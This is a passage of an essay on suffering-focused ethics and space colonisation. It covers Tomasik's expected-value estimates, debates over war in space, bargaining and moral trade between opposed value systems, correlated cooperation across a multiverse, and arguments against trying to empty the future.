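In a forum post that he was still adding to in March 2013, Tomasik explained why someone who accepts the 70 per cent estimate need not oppose efforts to keep humanity alive. If he had a button that would prevent colonisation, and had to decide at once, he would press it. But reducing extinction risk is not simply the opposite of pressing that button. Most of the disasters that people work to prevent, such as wars and pandemics, would leave survivors, who might build a poorer, more frightened and crueller society that settled space anyway. Preventing a disaster therefore makes colonisation a little more likely, but it may also make the colonisers more humane.

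Tomasik tried to compare these effects for work that prevents nuclear war:

(−0.4 × 0.004) + (0.16 × 0.05 × 0.2) = −0.0016 + 0.0016 = 0

- −0.4 is the expected value of colonisation, if it has a 70 per cent chance of being bad (−1) and a 30 per cent chance of being good (+1).
- 0.004 is the probability that a nuclear winter would end technological progress for good. Preventing it removes an obstacle to colonisation.
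- 0.16 is the probability of a nuclear war that civilisation survives. Tomasik guessed that there would be 40 of these for every permanent halt, and 40 × 0.004 = 0.16.
- 0.05 is how much less barbaric the future would be, on average, without such a war. A 5 per cent chance that war would double the suffering in a bad future gives this figure, and so does a 0.5 per cent chance that it would make the suffering eleven times as great.
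- 0.2 is the probability of colonisation.

He admitted choosing the numbers so that they balanced, though he thought them plausible. If avoiding war made the future only 2 per cent less barbaric, the total would be −0.00096, and the work would do harm by the standards of someone who wants less suffering. At 10 per cent, the total would be +0.0016.

The sum also mistakenly uses two different probabilities of colonisation. The harm on the left assumes that colonisation is certain once a permanent halt has been avoided, while the benefit on the right gives it a probability of 20 per cent. Using 20 per cent on both sides shrinks the harm to −0.00032 and makes the total +0.00128. Arguably, the 5 per cent should also apply to the average badness of 0.4 rather than to a full unit, but with both corrections the total is still positive, at +0.00032. Tomasik's own guesses therefore favour preventing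 nuclear war slightly more than he realised.

The argument depends heavily on the ratio of 40 survivable wars to one permanent halt. If a physics experiment destroyed the Earth, there would be no survivors to become crueller, so preventing it would only make colonisation more likely. Tomasik was warier of work on nanotechnology for a similar reason, and could not tell whether research on controlling AI would help. He is still almost undecided about such research, and his list of opinions gives a 52 per cent probability that advanced AI under human control would lead to less suffering, in expectation, than uncontrolled AI.

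Tomasik's evidence that disasters make people crueller was mainly that past societies were poorer, sicker and more chaotic than ours, and also more violent. This does not by itself show that a war today would affect how a distant civilisation treats simulated minds. Hardship can also teach compassion, and Tomasik noticed that many of the people he knew who gave priority to reducing suffering had been through severe trauma or depression. If competition rather than human choice ends up shaping the future, the character of today's society may hardly matter.

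Even so, improving a future with space colonisation may be a better use of resources than trying to prevent colonisation. Suppose a sum of money could either lower the probability of colonisation by a millionth of a percentage point or reduce the suffering that followed colonisation by two millionths of a per cent. If colonisation is more than 50 per cent likely, reducing the suffering does more good. Tomasik also expected the worst futures to be many times worse than ordinary bad ones.

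On 19 March 2013 he wrote in a new note at the top of the post that he was now less convinced by his argument, and more worried that people working against extinction might be causing astronomical amounts of suffering on balance. He did not turn against them, and the day before he had added a passage urging people who feared colonisation to remain allies of those who wanted it. Tomasik recommends a compromise in which colonisation goes ahead with stronger safeguards against suffering.

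### Rescuing life elsewhere

A more hopeful reply to the 70 per cent estimate is that a compassionate civilisation could go into space to relieve suffering already there. David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, called such expeditions cosmic rescue missions. In HedWeb's *Objections*, he suggests that self-copying robots could spread through the galaxy in millions or tens of millions of years. Evolution elsewhere may well have produced pain, because pleasure and pain guide an animal's behaviour efficiently. If no other civilisation is within reach, only our descendants could help these creatures. Pearce concedes that the argument contains "a lot of ifs", and that no human society has ever held together long enough to carry out such a project.

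Tomasik likes the idea but doubts it would outweigh the harm. Nobody has found any life to rescue, and most alien life may resemble bacteria or plants. Environmentalists might want to leave alien habitats alone, and others might not want to pay for the missions unless they could also mine the planets. Scattering capsules of microbes is easier than reforming an ecosystem, and there may be many more planets where life could survive than planets where it already exists. Even if every planet held suffering animals and humanity wanted to save them all, he expects the computing powered by those planets' stars would add more suffering than the rescuers removed.

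The argument for rescue is also in tension with the argument for getting ahead of aliens. Pearce's argument depends on a universe with many suffering animals and hardly any civilisations, while the argument for colonising first depends on a high probability that other civilisations are on their way. Both conditions could hold in different regions of space, but evidence that advanced life is rare supports the argument for rescue and weakens the argument for colonising first.

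### The dispute over war in space

Torres, a writer on existential risks, gave a different reason to fear colonisation in a 2018 paper for the journal *Futures*. In a summary for Nautilus, Torres predicted that settlers on different worlds would evolve apart and redesign their bodies and brains until they became separate species that could barely understand one another. Unable to trust their neighbours, they would arm in self-defence, and the neighbours would see a threat and arm too. No government could police them as states do on Earth, because the distances would be too great. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about eighty years to reach the planet Gliese 581 d, and news of its arrival would take another twenty to come back. Threats of retaliation would not keep the peace either, because the victim of an attack might never learn which of the many species was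 responsible.

Torres concluded that every delay in colonising space is desirable, relying on maximin, a rule that recommends the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Maximin ignores probability, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a cosmic war could determine the choice. In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher objects that this style of reasoning could also rule out many everyday activities because of far-fetched dangers. He also thinks distance might prevent wars, because people fight over resources they both want, and colonists have little reason to care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing.

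The astrobiologist Ćirković (2019) disputes the argument in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. Aggression is a product of natural selection, and he expects beings who design themselves to leave it behind. He also argues that defenders would have a huge advantage over invaders from another star, and that invaders seeking resources could go to one of the billions of undefended stars instead. In response to Torres's idea of weapons that could destroy galaxies, he calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take at least ten million years and the energy from converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns. He adds that people who stay on Earth will also alter themselves and grow apart, and their enemies will be much closer.

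Ćirković's points about distance and energy are convincing, but his confidence that future beings will be peaceful is as speculative as Torres's fear that they will not be. He also objects that Torres assumes there are no aliens who could colonise space. He argues that if humans hold back, some other species will fill the galaxy, and it might not cause less suffering. This repeats the earlier comparison with aliens, but without numbers. On Tomasik's scores, the argument requires a probability of more than 75 per cent that the aliens will come, and the belief that humans would be kinder.

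Refuting Torres's argument would not answer Tomasik's, because wild animals, simulated minds and suffering subroutines could all exist in a civilisation that never fought a war. Ćirković replies that simulations would also have benefits, which would make up for the suffering even on the most suffering-averse moral theories. This is mistaken, because strict negative utilitarianism does not allow benefits to make up for suffering.

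Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, takes some of Torres's worry seriously. He cites an estimate that a government can hold together if messages take no more than about three months to cross its territory. Mars is well within that range, but the nearest star is 4.2 light-years away. He also sees a benefit that Torres overlooked. Raising livestock in a space colony would be impractical, so colonists would have a strong incentive to perfect meat grown without animals, which could help end factory farming on Earth.

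Gottlieb tentatively concludes that we should colonise space. He would call the result a suffering catastrophe only if lives were on the whole vastly worse than they would otherwise have been. A population a billion times larger than today's, with the same proportion of miserable lives, would not qualify, although by Tomasik's measure it would contain a billion times as much suffering.

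## 2013 to 2017: reasons for people with opposed values to compromise

Tomasik advises people who fear space colonisation to accept it in return for safeguards. This advice applies a general argument about bargaining. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argues that opposed sides have reason to compromise if each expects to get more of what it wants from a deal than from a fight, even if neither respects the other's values. He credits the researcher Carl Shulman, whose case for cooperating with other value systems he at first resisted.

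### A deal that beats a fight

Tomasik imagines two groups racing to build the first AI powerful enough to control the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to relieve that suffering, even if this means eliminating most wild habitats. Each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and the winner will impose its values everywhere. If complete victory is worth 100 to a side and defeat is worth 0, each side's expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50.

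But the ecologists do not value every animal equally. They may care more about the variety of species than about the number of organisms, and more about large, majestic animals than about termites. The welfarists could offer to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species. They could also provide robot animals and simulated wildlife designed not to suffer. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists would find this about 60 per cent as good as complete victory. Both sides would get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

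To see where the extra ten points come from, imagine a graph of all possible outcomes, with their value to the welfarists along the bottom and their value to the ecologists up the side. A straight line between the two complete victories shows what the sides can expect from a fight, depending on the odds. The best possible deals form a curve between the same two points, called the frontier. Tomasik uses this formula for it:

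ecologists' value = 100 − (welfarists' value)² / 100

| Value to welfarists | Value to ecologists, best deal | Value to ecologists, fight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 96 | 80 |
| 40 | 84 | 60 |
| 60 | 64 | 40 |
| 80 | 36 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The ecologists lose only 4 points when the welfarists gain their first 20, because those gains come from animals the ecologists hardly care about, but they lose 36 when the welfarists gain their last 20. The frontier therefore bows outwards, above the line for a fight, and wherever it lies above that line both sides can gain from a deal. The offer of 60 each could still be improved, since the ecologists could have 64 without any loss to the welfarists.

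If the two sides' values were directly opposed, there would be no such gain. Suppose the ecologists wanted each animal to stay exactly as much as the welfarists wanted it gone. Every point one side gained would then be a point the other lost, and the frontier would be the same straight line as for a fight. A deal could still avoid the losses from fighting, but neither side would get more of what it wanted.

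The frontier can even bow inwards. Someone might think the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. Half the matter in the reachable universe would then be worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so this person would rather have an even chance of getting everything than a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such values are rare. Many people have the opposite attitude. Someone who only wants to live forever, for example, needs a tiny share of the universe, and would gladly trade a small chance of owning it all for that share.

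### Dividing the gain

The argument so far shows that both sides can gain from a deal, but not how much each should get. To settle that, Tomasik uses the Nash bargaining solution, proposed by the mathematician John Nash. Each side's gain is what it gets from a deal minus what it would expect without an agreement, and the solution is the deal with the largest product of the two gains. On Tomasik's curve, with even odds, it gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63.

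Now suppose the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning. Without a deal, they expect 80 and the welfarists expect 20:

| Welfarists get | Ecologists get | Welfarists' gain | Ecologists' gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 94.2 | 4 | 14.2 | 57 |
| 28 | 92.2 | 8 | 12.2 | 97 |
| 32 | 89.8 | 12 | 9.8 | 117 |
| 34 | 88.4 | 14 | 8.4 | 118 |
| 36 | 87.0 | 16 | 7.0 | 113 |
| 40 | 84.0 | 20 | 4.0 | 80 |

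The exact solution is about 33 for the welfarists and 89 for the ecologists. Finding it does not require a common unit for the two sides' values, because doubling every number on one side's scale would double every product, and the same deal would still have the largest one.

The weaker side still gets much less. Tomasik admits that this offends our sense of fairness, but he thinks it is unavoidable, since a side that could expect more from a fight has no reason to accept less in a deal. He also warns against settling too early, because the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small but could grow, and a bargain made now would reflect its present weakness. Economists do not agree on which method of division to use when there are three or more factions.

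### The proposed deal on colonisation

In his essay on future suffering, Tomasik argues that people who try to stop colonisation have only a tiny chance of success, because others would keep developing the technology and end up with most of the world's power. He would rather have a good chance of preventing part of the suffering than a tiny chance of preventing all of it.

Suppose that fighting colonisation has a 2 per cent chance of stopping it, and that Tomasik's curve describes the possible deals. People who want less suffering score colonisation without safeguards at 0 and no colonisation at 100, while people who want colonisation score them the other way round. A fight is then worth 2 to the first group and 98 to the second, and the Nash solution gives them about 9 and 99. If the first group's scale is proportional to suffering, the deal prevents about 9 per cent of the suffering that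 unrestricted colonisation would add, whereas a fight prevents 2 per cent on average.

This result depends on the curve being almost flat at first, so that the colonisers lose less than one point by providing the first 9 points of safeguards. Some safeguards might well require that little sacrifice. Tomasik compares software that suffers to pollution, and suggests that people who care about it could pay others to use slightly costlier programs that do not suffer. Colonisers could also agree not to take wildlife with them. If safeguards required larger sacrifices, the curve would be closer to a straight line, and the weaker side would get little more than 2.

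The deal also protects people who fear colonisation in case they are wrong about it, since colonisation would still go ahead if it turned out to prevent more suffering than it caused. Tomasik hopes the deal would keep them on good terms with the colonisers, who will later make many decisions about simulations and software that can suffer. Open hostility could turn "suffering reducers" into a term of abuse, although almost everyone wants less suffering.

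Timing is a harder problem, because the opponents of colonisation would give up their opposition now, while the colonisers would make their concessions later, when they might no longer need anyone's consent. Tomasik therefore thinks the factions should divide up the reachable universe before the first probes leave. Later talks would be very slow, since sending representatives to the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light-years across, and sending the decisions back would take 110 million years. Distant regions also could not easily check whether the others had kept their promises. Tomasik suggests settling every region with a mixture of factions that could watch one another, but even this would fail if the factions' goals drifted over billions of years.

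### Helping rivals without a contract

People often cooperate without a formal bargain. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) recommends helping rival groups when this would benefit them a lot and require little sacrifice, and stopping if they prove uncooperative. The paper's example is two clubs at a university fair that promote the rival text editors Emacs and Vi. Each club thinks the other does harm, and considers two people joining its rival as bad as losing one new member of its own.

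A club can spend an hour helping to organise the fair, which brings ten new members to each club, or working on its own stall, which brings fifteen to itself and none to its rival. If both help with the fair, each gets 20 new members and subtracts 10 for its rival's 20, so the result is worth 10. The other results, with the Emacs club's score first, are:

| | Vi club helps | Vi club works on its stall |
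|---|---|---|
| Emacs club helps | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| Emacs club works on its stall | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

Whatever the other club does, each scores 10 points more by working on its own stall. But if both do that, they score 7.5 each instead of 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating but both would be better off if they cooperated.

Repetition can change the best choice. Suppose each club helps until the other lets it down, and then never helps again. A club that lets its rival down scores 20 once and 7.5 at every later fair, while one that keeps helping scores 10 every time. Helping is worthwhile if, after each fair, the probability of another is at least 80 per cent. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which the most successful programs were never the first to stop cooperating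 but did retaliate. Tomasik concludes that people who fear colonisation should likewise not be the first to turn on its supporters, but could withdraw their help for a time if the supporters ignored suffering.

A group known for treating its opponents fairly will also find it easier to get help from people it has not dealt with before. The Center advises against secretly harming other value systems, because a single discovery could ruin that reputation. Its argument from moral uncertainty would apply even if nobody returned favours. With another upbringing we might have held our opponents' values, and new arguments may yet persuade us of them, so our opponents' beliefs are some evidence about what we would believe if we were wiser. The Center regards this as an extra reason to compromise rather than a necessary one.

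None of this guarantees that the other side will cooperate. The Center cites Barack Obama, who it thinks repeatedly made concessions to Republicans and got nothing back. Cooperation is also harder to sustain in large groups, where it is difficult to punish one selfish member without hurting everyone else. The Center agrees with Tomasik's deal on colonisation and asks for restraint from the other side too, saying that those who want to settle space should work on making it more humane rather than more likely.

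### Moral trade

Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) treats the subject more generally, defining moral trade as trade that is possible because the parties have different moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animals, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and does not think animals matter morally. Paul agrees to stop eating meat, and Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Neither would have done this otherwise, and each thinks the world is better for it.

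People who are directly opposed on one issue can still trade if they agree on another. For example, suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they instead give the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both like. The deal can work even if they disagree about how effective the campaigns are. If each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other, each sees the two planned donations as equivalent to $500 for their own side. Each should then prefer the deal if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign. Tomasik suggests that supporters and opponents of colonisation could cancel their funding in the same way.

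Sometimes no single option is better for both sides than doing nothing. Two people might achieve much more by working together for an afternoon, but each would slightly prefer working alone to helping with the other's project. Ord suggests that they toss a coin to decide which project to work on, or that they choose one person's project and that person redirects some charitable donations to a cause the other prefers.

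Moral trade does not require the parties to be consequentialists. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong can still make trades that involve no lies, and may be a more reliable partner. Ord points out that under most forms of consequentialism, a person should break an agreement if doing so had better results and nobody could punish it. This problem is acute for strict negative utilitarians, who need something to lose by breaking a long bargain if they are to be credible partners in it.

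### Trust and unequal power

Ord divides the problem of trust into two parts. One is knowing whether the other side is keeping its promise, which is difficult when Paul could eat a steak without Victoria finding out. The parties can check receipts, renew the agreement each year, or each leave a deposit with a third party and lose it if they break the deal. A large enough deposit can keep both sides honest even when cheating would probably go unnoticed.

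They also need to know what the other side would have done without the deal. If Paul was about to become a vegetarian anyway, Victoria is paying for nothing. A contract can't establish what Paul would have done, and Paul himself may not know. Ord thinks the problem is smallest in short agreements between people who trust each other's honesty. The colonisation deal is at the opposite extreme. Colonisers might have adopted some safeguards anyway, and the other side might never have had a realistic chance of stopping them. Trade can also reward bad behaviour, for example if someone takes up eating meat in the hope that others will pay them to stop.

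Overconfidence is another reason why deals fail. In Tomasik's example, if each side believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, neither will accept a deal worth less than 70 to it. But a deal worth 70 to the welfarists is worth at most 51 to the ecologists. On his curve, no deal is possible once both sides put their own chances above about 62 per cent. Some people also regard their values as sacred. Offering them money makes them less willing to compromise, though they may give up one sacred value in exchange for another.

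Bargains reflect the power of the parties, so the outcome depends on who takes part. The animals or simulated minds that might suffer have no power, and their interests count in a deal only to the extent that someone powerful cares about them. Ord concedes that a trade can make the world worse by the standards of people outside it. He thinks this would seldom outweigh the benefits if people of all moral views traded, but that offers little reassurance if only a few groups can trade.

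### When trade could produce a good future

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, applies these ideas to a world with AI far more intelligent than people. Forethought assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, and doubts that everyone will ever agree on what those futures are. It thinks the most likely way to reach one is for some people to arrive at the right moral view and trade with the rest. Advanced AI could help by finding deals that people had overlooked and making contracts that nobody could break.

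Compromise could bring very large gains when groups want different things. Suppose most people want a pleasant version of ordinary life, while a minority of utilitarians want as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other galaxy within reach, and both would get almost everything they wanted. Groups can also share the same resources. If some people value only bliss and others mainly value wisdom, they might create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise.

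Groups gain much less from trade when they always want more resources and want to use them in incompatible ways. This is the same problem as the straight frontier, on a larger scale. Forethought adds that people with similar values may have less to offer each other than people with very different values do. Two believers who think worship matters most, but worship different gods, may find no activity that satisfies both, while either could more easily make a deal with an environmentalist.

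People of ordinary means may soon have enough of the goods they want, which leaves a lot for others. Once they are enormously rich, they may want ever more galaxies. This is a reason to bargain early, contrary to Tomasik's advice that a growing movement should wait. Forethought's other main worry is that a few people will hold most of the power, in which case there may be nobody to bargain for the right moral view. Even if power is less concentrated, a majority could ban things that it cares little about but a minority values highly.

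### Threats

The same conditions that allow trade also allow extortion. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Trade leaves both sides better off than if they had never met, whereas extortion leaves Bob worse off whether he gives in or refuses.

A threat can substantially change the Nash solution, because the solution depends on what happens if talks fail. Suppose the ecologists and welfarists again have even odds of winning a fight, but the ecologists credibly announce that, if talks fail and they win, they will create so many suffering animals that the welfarists would score the result at −60 instead of 0. The welfarists' expected value from a fight falls from 50 to 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20. The Nash solution then moves from about 61 for the welfarists and 63 for the ecologists to about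 48 and 77. The welfarists now get less than they could have expected from a fight before the threat, even though the ecologists have not carried it out.

The results are worse if someone carries out a threat. At the 1:1,000 exchange rate in the earlier population example, suffering in 1 per cent of cases outweighs happiness in the other 99. Forethought likewise concludes that spending even a small share of resources on carrying out threats could ruin the future, according to views that give bad things much more weight than good ones. If threats can be prevented, it expects trade to produce a mostly great future on every kind of view it considers except those on which more resources are always better.

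People who prioritize preventing suffering have particular reason to worry about extortion, because creating suffering may be the easiest way to pressure them, and they have to reveal what they care about in order to trade. Forethought doubts that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, since some groups expect to gain from making them. Little public research on threats exists, partly because writing about them might encourage them, though some researchers are looking for technical ways to make them harmless. Any case for compromise is therefore incomplete without some protection against extortion.

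### Cooperation without contact

The parties to all these bargains can communicate. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld argues that we also have reason to promote the values of beings we will never meet, who cannot observe or repay us.

He begins with a game adapted from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter that lets them either give $2 to each of the other players or take $5 for themselves. They cannot talk to one another, and each wants only to make money. If everyone gives, each player gets 19 × $2 = $38, but if everyone takes, each gets $5. Whatever the others do, a player who takes is $5 better off than one who gives.

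The letter adds that the organiser chose people who think alike about such problems. If the others were exact copies of you in the same situation, they would do whatever you did, so you would get $38 by giving and $5 by taking. If they are merely similar, your choice is still evidence about theirs. Suppose the probability that each of the others gives is higher by q if you give. You can then expect 38q dollars more from them if you give than if you take. If q is above about 13 per cent, this is more than the $5 you give up. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

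Oesterheld does not think it matters much between people on Earth, who seldom reason so alike and usually have better evidence about what others will do. But the universe may be vast or infinite, or there may be many universes. In that case, there would be beings somewhere who think about decisions as we do but want different things. Some of them would care about what happens here, just as some of us care about what happens there. If we help their values when we can do so with little loss to our own, that is evidence that beings like us elsewhere are helping ours.

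Someone who cares only about suffering might live in a world that has almost none left. They could reduce it slightly further, for a gain of 1 unit, or create a thriving society that others would value at 100 units. Elsewhere, someone who cares only about art might live in a world full of art and misery, and could relieve a lot of the misery at little loss to the art. If the two reason alike, each should help the other's values. This holds even if they can't help each other directly, as long as each belongs to a large group whose members help one another's values when they can.

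Even a weak correlation between agents' decisions can be enough to justify cooperation if the group is large. If our cooperation makes each of a billion agents 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more of them to do so. In a simple case with perfect correlation, each agent can either gain b units for its own values or give c units to each of k other agents chosen at random. If they all give, each receives kc units on average, so giving is better whenever kc is greater than b. With one recipient, giving is better whenever the recipient's values would gain more than the giver's own values would from keeping the benefit.

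### The compromise utility function

Real agents differ in what they want and what they can do, so they need a rule for deciding whom to help. Oesterheld proposes that they all maximise the same compromise utility function, a weighted sum of their separate utility functions, which are numerical measures of how good each outcome is by an agent's own values:

u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first agent's utility function, λ₁ is its weight, and so on. The economist John Harsanyi proved that a compromise must be equivalent to such a sum if it obeys the usual axioms of expected utility and ranks one gamble at least as high as another whenever every agent does. When each agent's actions contribute separately to the total, everyone can maximise this function in their own part of the universe without knowing what the others are doing.

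The weights are more contentious. If an agent gives its own values extra weight, others who reason alike would do the same, which can leave them all worse off. Suppose two agents can each produce either 10 units for their own values or 15 for the other's. If both give their own values double weight, each compares 20 with 15 and produces the 10 units for its own values, whereas both would get 15 if they used equal weights.

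Agents seeking a compromise also can't simply set the best outcome for each of them at 1 and the worst at 0. If a beggar and a millionaire then gave equal weight to both sets of values, the millionaire would give up half a fortune and get little in return. Oesterheld prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the compromise, though he leaves open how to measure that gain.

He believed that any biased set of weights would leave possible gains unused, but had no proof. Johannes Treutlein took up the problem in *Modeling Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2023), which formally models bargaining between agents who are uncertain about one another's values and circumstances. In the model, the agents must all maximise the same weighted sum to reach an outcome where none of them could do better without making another worse off. Treutlein suggests that the Nash bargaining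 solution could be a natural way to settle on the same compromise without communicating.

### Objections to correlated cooperation

The argument depends on a disputed view of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, the standard rival, people should consider only what their actions cause. Our choices cannot cause anything in places we can never reach, so the argument fails on this theory. Under evidential decision theory, people should also consider what a choice indicates about the world. This theory and several newer ones support cooperation between similar agents. Oesterheld finds the case against causal decision theory much more convincing, but concedes that most philosophers seem to favour it. In a survey he cites, about 30 per cent chose the causal answer to the best-known test case and about 20 per cent chose the rival answer. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely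 to choose the causal answer.

Critics say that reasoning from correlations leads to absurd choices. In one example, a gene causes both throat abscesses and a liking for chewing gum, while gum itself protects against abscesses. People who chew gum have more abscesses, so someone who reasons from correlations would apparently refuse a useful treatment. Oesterheld replies that this correlation comes from a gene, not from two minds working through the same argument. Someone who decides about gum after reading the research may also learn nothing about their genes from the decision.

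Oesterheld argues that people with any goals can use the same decision theory, since it tells them how to pursue their goals and not which goals to have. This is his reply to the objection that our decisions may be correlated only with those of near-copies of ourselves, who share our values and so have nothing to trade. He observes that Tomasik and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky both take non-causal reasoning seriously but have very different values. Their example shows that this combination is possible, but not how common it is or how strongly their decisions are linked.

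We also know very little about what distant beings want. Oesterheld hopes that studying evolution will let us make educated guesses, and points out that we need only benefit many of these beings, not any particular species. He recommends helping several value systems at once and making sure that our better-informed descendants can continue the work. Even so, this uncertainty makes it hard to say how much anyone should give up for distant beings.

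Oesterheld's argument could help people who accept it with one obstacle to ordinary bargains, the lack of enforcement. A causal decision theorist has no reason to keep an unenforceable promise once breaking it becomes advantageous. Someone who reasons as Oesterheld does may have a reason to keep it even when cheating would go undetected, because cheating would be evidence that similar agents elsewhere were cheating too. But opponents who do not already share this view of rationality would still want ordinary guarantees.

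## From 2015: why trying to empty the future would raise expected suffering

Two short works from 2015, both by people who give priority to reducing suffering, argue that trying to empty the future of sentient beings is a mistake even for someone who cares only about suffering. They reject an objection that a strict negative utilitarian might make to bargaining. People bargain when they expect more from a deal than from a fight, but a future without sentient beings would contain no suffering, so a strict negative utilitarian might think it worth fighting for even at very poor odds.

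The *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* (2015), published anonymously, covers two versions of the view, one about suffering and the other about thwarted preferences. On the second version, human extinction is bad in itself because almost everyone alive strongly prefers that it not happen, although in theory enough frustrated preferences in the future could outweigh that. On both versions, the FAQ advises negative utilitarians not to try to make extinction more likely, because doing so would be very bad by their own standards.

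The other work, Vinding's *Anti-natalism and the future of suffering* (2015), considers the gentler proposal that people should stop having children. It argues that humanity can minimise future suffering only by engaging with the world, not by opting out of it. His later *Antinatalism and reducing suffering* (2021) warns of "suspicious convergence". An example is someone who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts, then learns that a friend cares only about human welfare and claims that the opera is best for that too. There are countless ways to influence the future, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if persuading people not to have children were also the best way to reduce suffering.

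An empty future has the least suffering by definition, so a negative utilitarian could answer that this convergence is not suspicious. But an attempt to empty the future could have many other outcomes.

### Whether there is a future, and how bad it is

The short answer in the FAQ compares three futures: an empty one, in which nothing from Earth ever spreads into space; a decent one, in which civilisation spreads and concern for suffering has some influence alongside other values; and an awful one, in which things go terribly wrong. On this view, the empty and decent futures differ much less than the decent and awful ones do.

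Some illustrative scores show what follows if this is right. Let no future score 0, a decent future −1 and an awful one −100, and suppose that 10 per cent of possible futures, weighted by probability, are awful and the rest decent. The expected score is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−100) = −10.9. Now compare two ways of shifting one percentage point of probability:

- Turning awful futures into decent ones gains 0.01 × 99 = 0.99.
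- Preventing futures of both kinds, in proportion, gains 0.01 × 10.9 = 0.109.

The first shift is worth nine times as much as the second. Preventing only awful futures would gain 1.00, slightly more than making them decent. But someone who prevents a future cannot know which kind it would have been, and on these figures it would have been decent nine times out of ten.

The comparison assumes that both shifts are equally difficult, and there is no evidence for that. If the same effort could either prevent ten points of all futures or improve one point of awful ones, prevention would come out ahead, by 1.09 to 0.99. The share of awful futures matters too:

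| Share of futures that are awful | Gain from making one point of awful futures decent | Gain from preventing one point of all futures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.11 | 9 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.51 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.1 |

The argument is therefore weakest for people who are almost sure that the future will be awful, who are also the most likely to need it. Assuming that the awful futures are even worse does not strengthen it much, because the ratio can never exceed one divided by their share, which is ten if their share is 10 per cent. The awful futures must also be more than about twice as bad as the decent ones, or prevention reduces expected suffering more even when both shifts are equally difficult. These are all matters of judgement, because nobody has evidence about how suffering varies across possible futures.

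An empty future may still attract people for a psychological reason. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, points out that we are keener to help ten people out of twenty than ten out of a hundred. Ajantaival cites an experiment in which people preferred helping 225 out of 300 to helping 230 out of 920, though most agreed on reflection that the larger number should count for more. On the scores above, abolishing all the suffering in a decent future prevents one unit, while reducing the suffering in an awful future by 2 per cent prevents two, but the first feels more like solving the problem.

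Ajantaival relates this to what he calls utopianism, the habit of judging actions by whether they lead to a perfect final state. A consequentialist should add up everything that happens along the way. The last step towards a world without suffering counts for no more than any earlier step of the same size.

### Hostility that ends cooperation

Classical utilitarians, and anyone with ordinary moral views, would see an attempt to end humanity's future as close to the worst thing a person could do. The FAQ warns that it would provoke intense hostility and make compromise impossible. People who fear space colonisation would then lose the safeguards they might have negotiated, because nobody would offer a deal to people who seemed to be trying to kill them.

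An attempt to empty the future would be harder to forgive than an ordinary betrayal. Vinding reports that in computer tournaments where players sometimes made mistakes, the most successful strategies forgave about one betrayal in ten, so that a single error did not set off endless retaliation. But forgiveness makes sense only if there will be another round. A successful attempt would leave nobody to retaliate, so other people would have to act beforehand, on suspicion. They could suspect everyone who prioritizes reducing suffering, including those who oppose any such attempt.

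People working to reduce suffering have a lot of goodwill to lose. Vinding cites a Future of Life Institute survey in which more than 14,000 people said what a future civilisation should aim for. The most popular answer was minimising suffering. Many who chose it probably had something milder than negative utilitarianism in mind, but they might well support work against the worst futures. Trying to empty the future in the name of compassion would make that support harder to win.

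Even small groups can affect how others see a cause. Ajantaival gives the example of a few activists who try to shut down factory farms by force. The world might be better if everyone agreed to close the farms, but the activists would probably fail, and more powerful groups would turn against them and their cause. He distinguishes what a whole society should do if it agreed on its goals from what a small group should do with the little influence it has. Arguments for an empty world are often about what a whole society should do, but anyone thinking of acting on them has to decide what to do with a small group's influence.

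The FAQ acknowledges that some readers might take negative utilitarianism as a reason to attempt destruction, and calls this a genuine cause for concern. It recommends promoting the view only alongside the case for cooperation. It also advises restraint in milder conflicts, such as those over shelters that would help humanity survive a disaster. These shelters might be bad by negative utilitarian standards, because the survivors could rebuild a less humane civilisation. The FAQ advises negative utilitarians to explain this worry to the people building shelters rather than oppose them with hostility. The two sides might even agree to drop the dispute and work together on something they both value.

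The increase in expected suffering from hostility would depend on what the cooperation would have achieved, which nobody has measured. If people with other values were never going to make concessions, there would be less to lose. But even a clumsy attempt to empty the future could damage trust as much as one that nearly succeeded.

### Survivors with worse values

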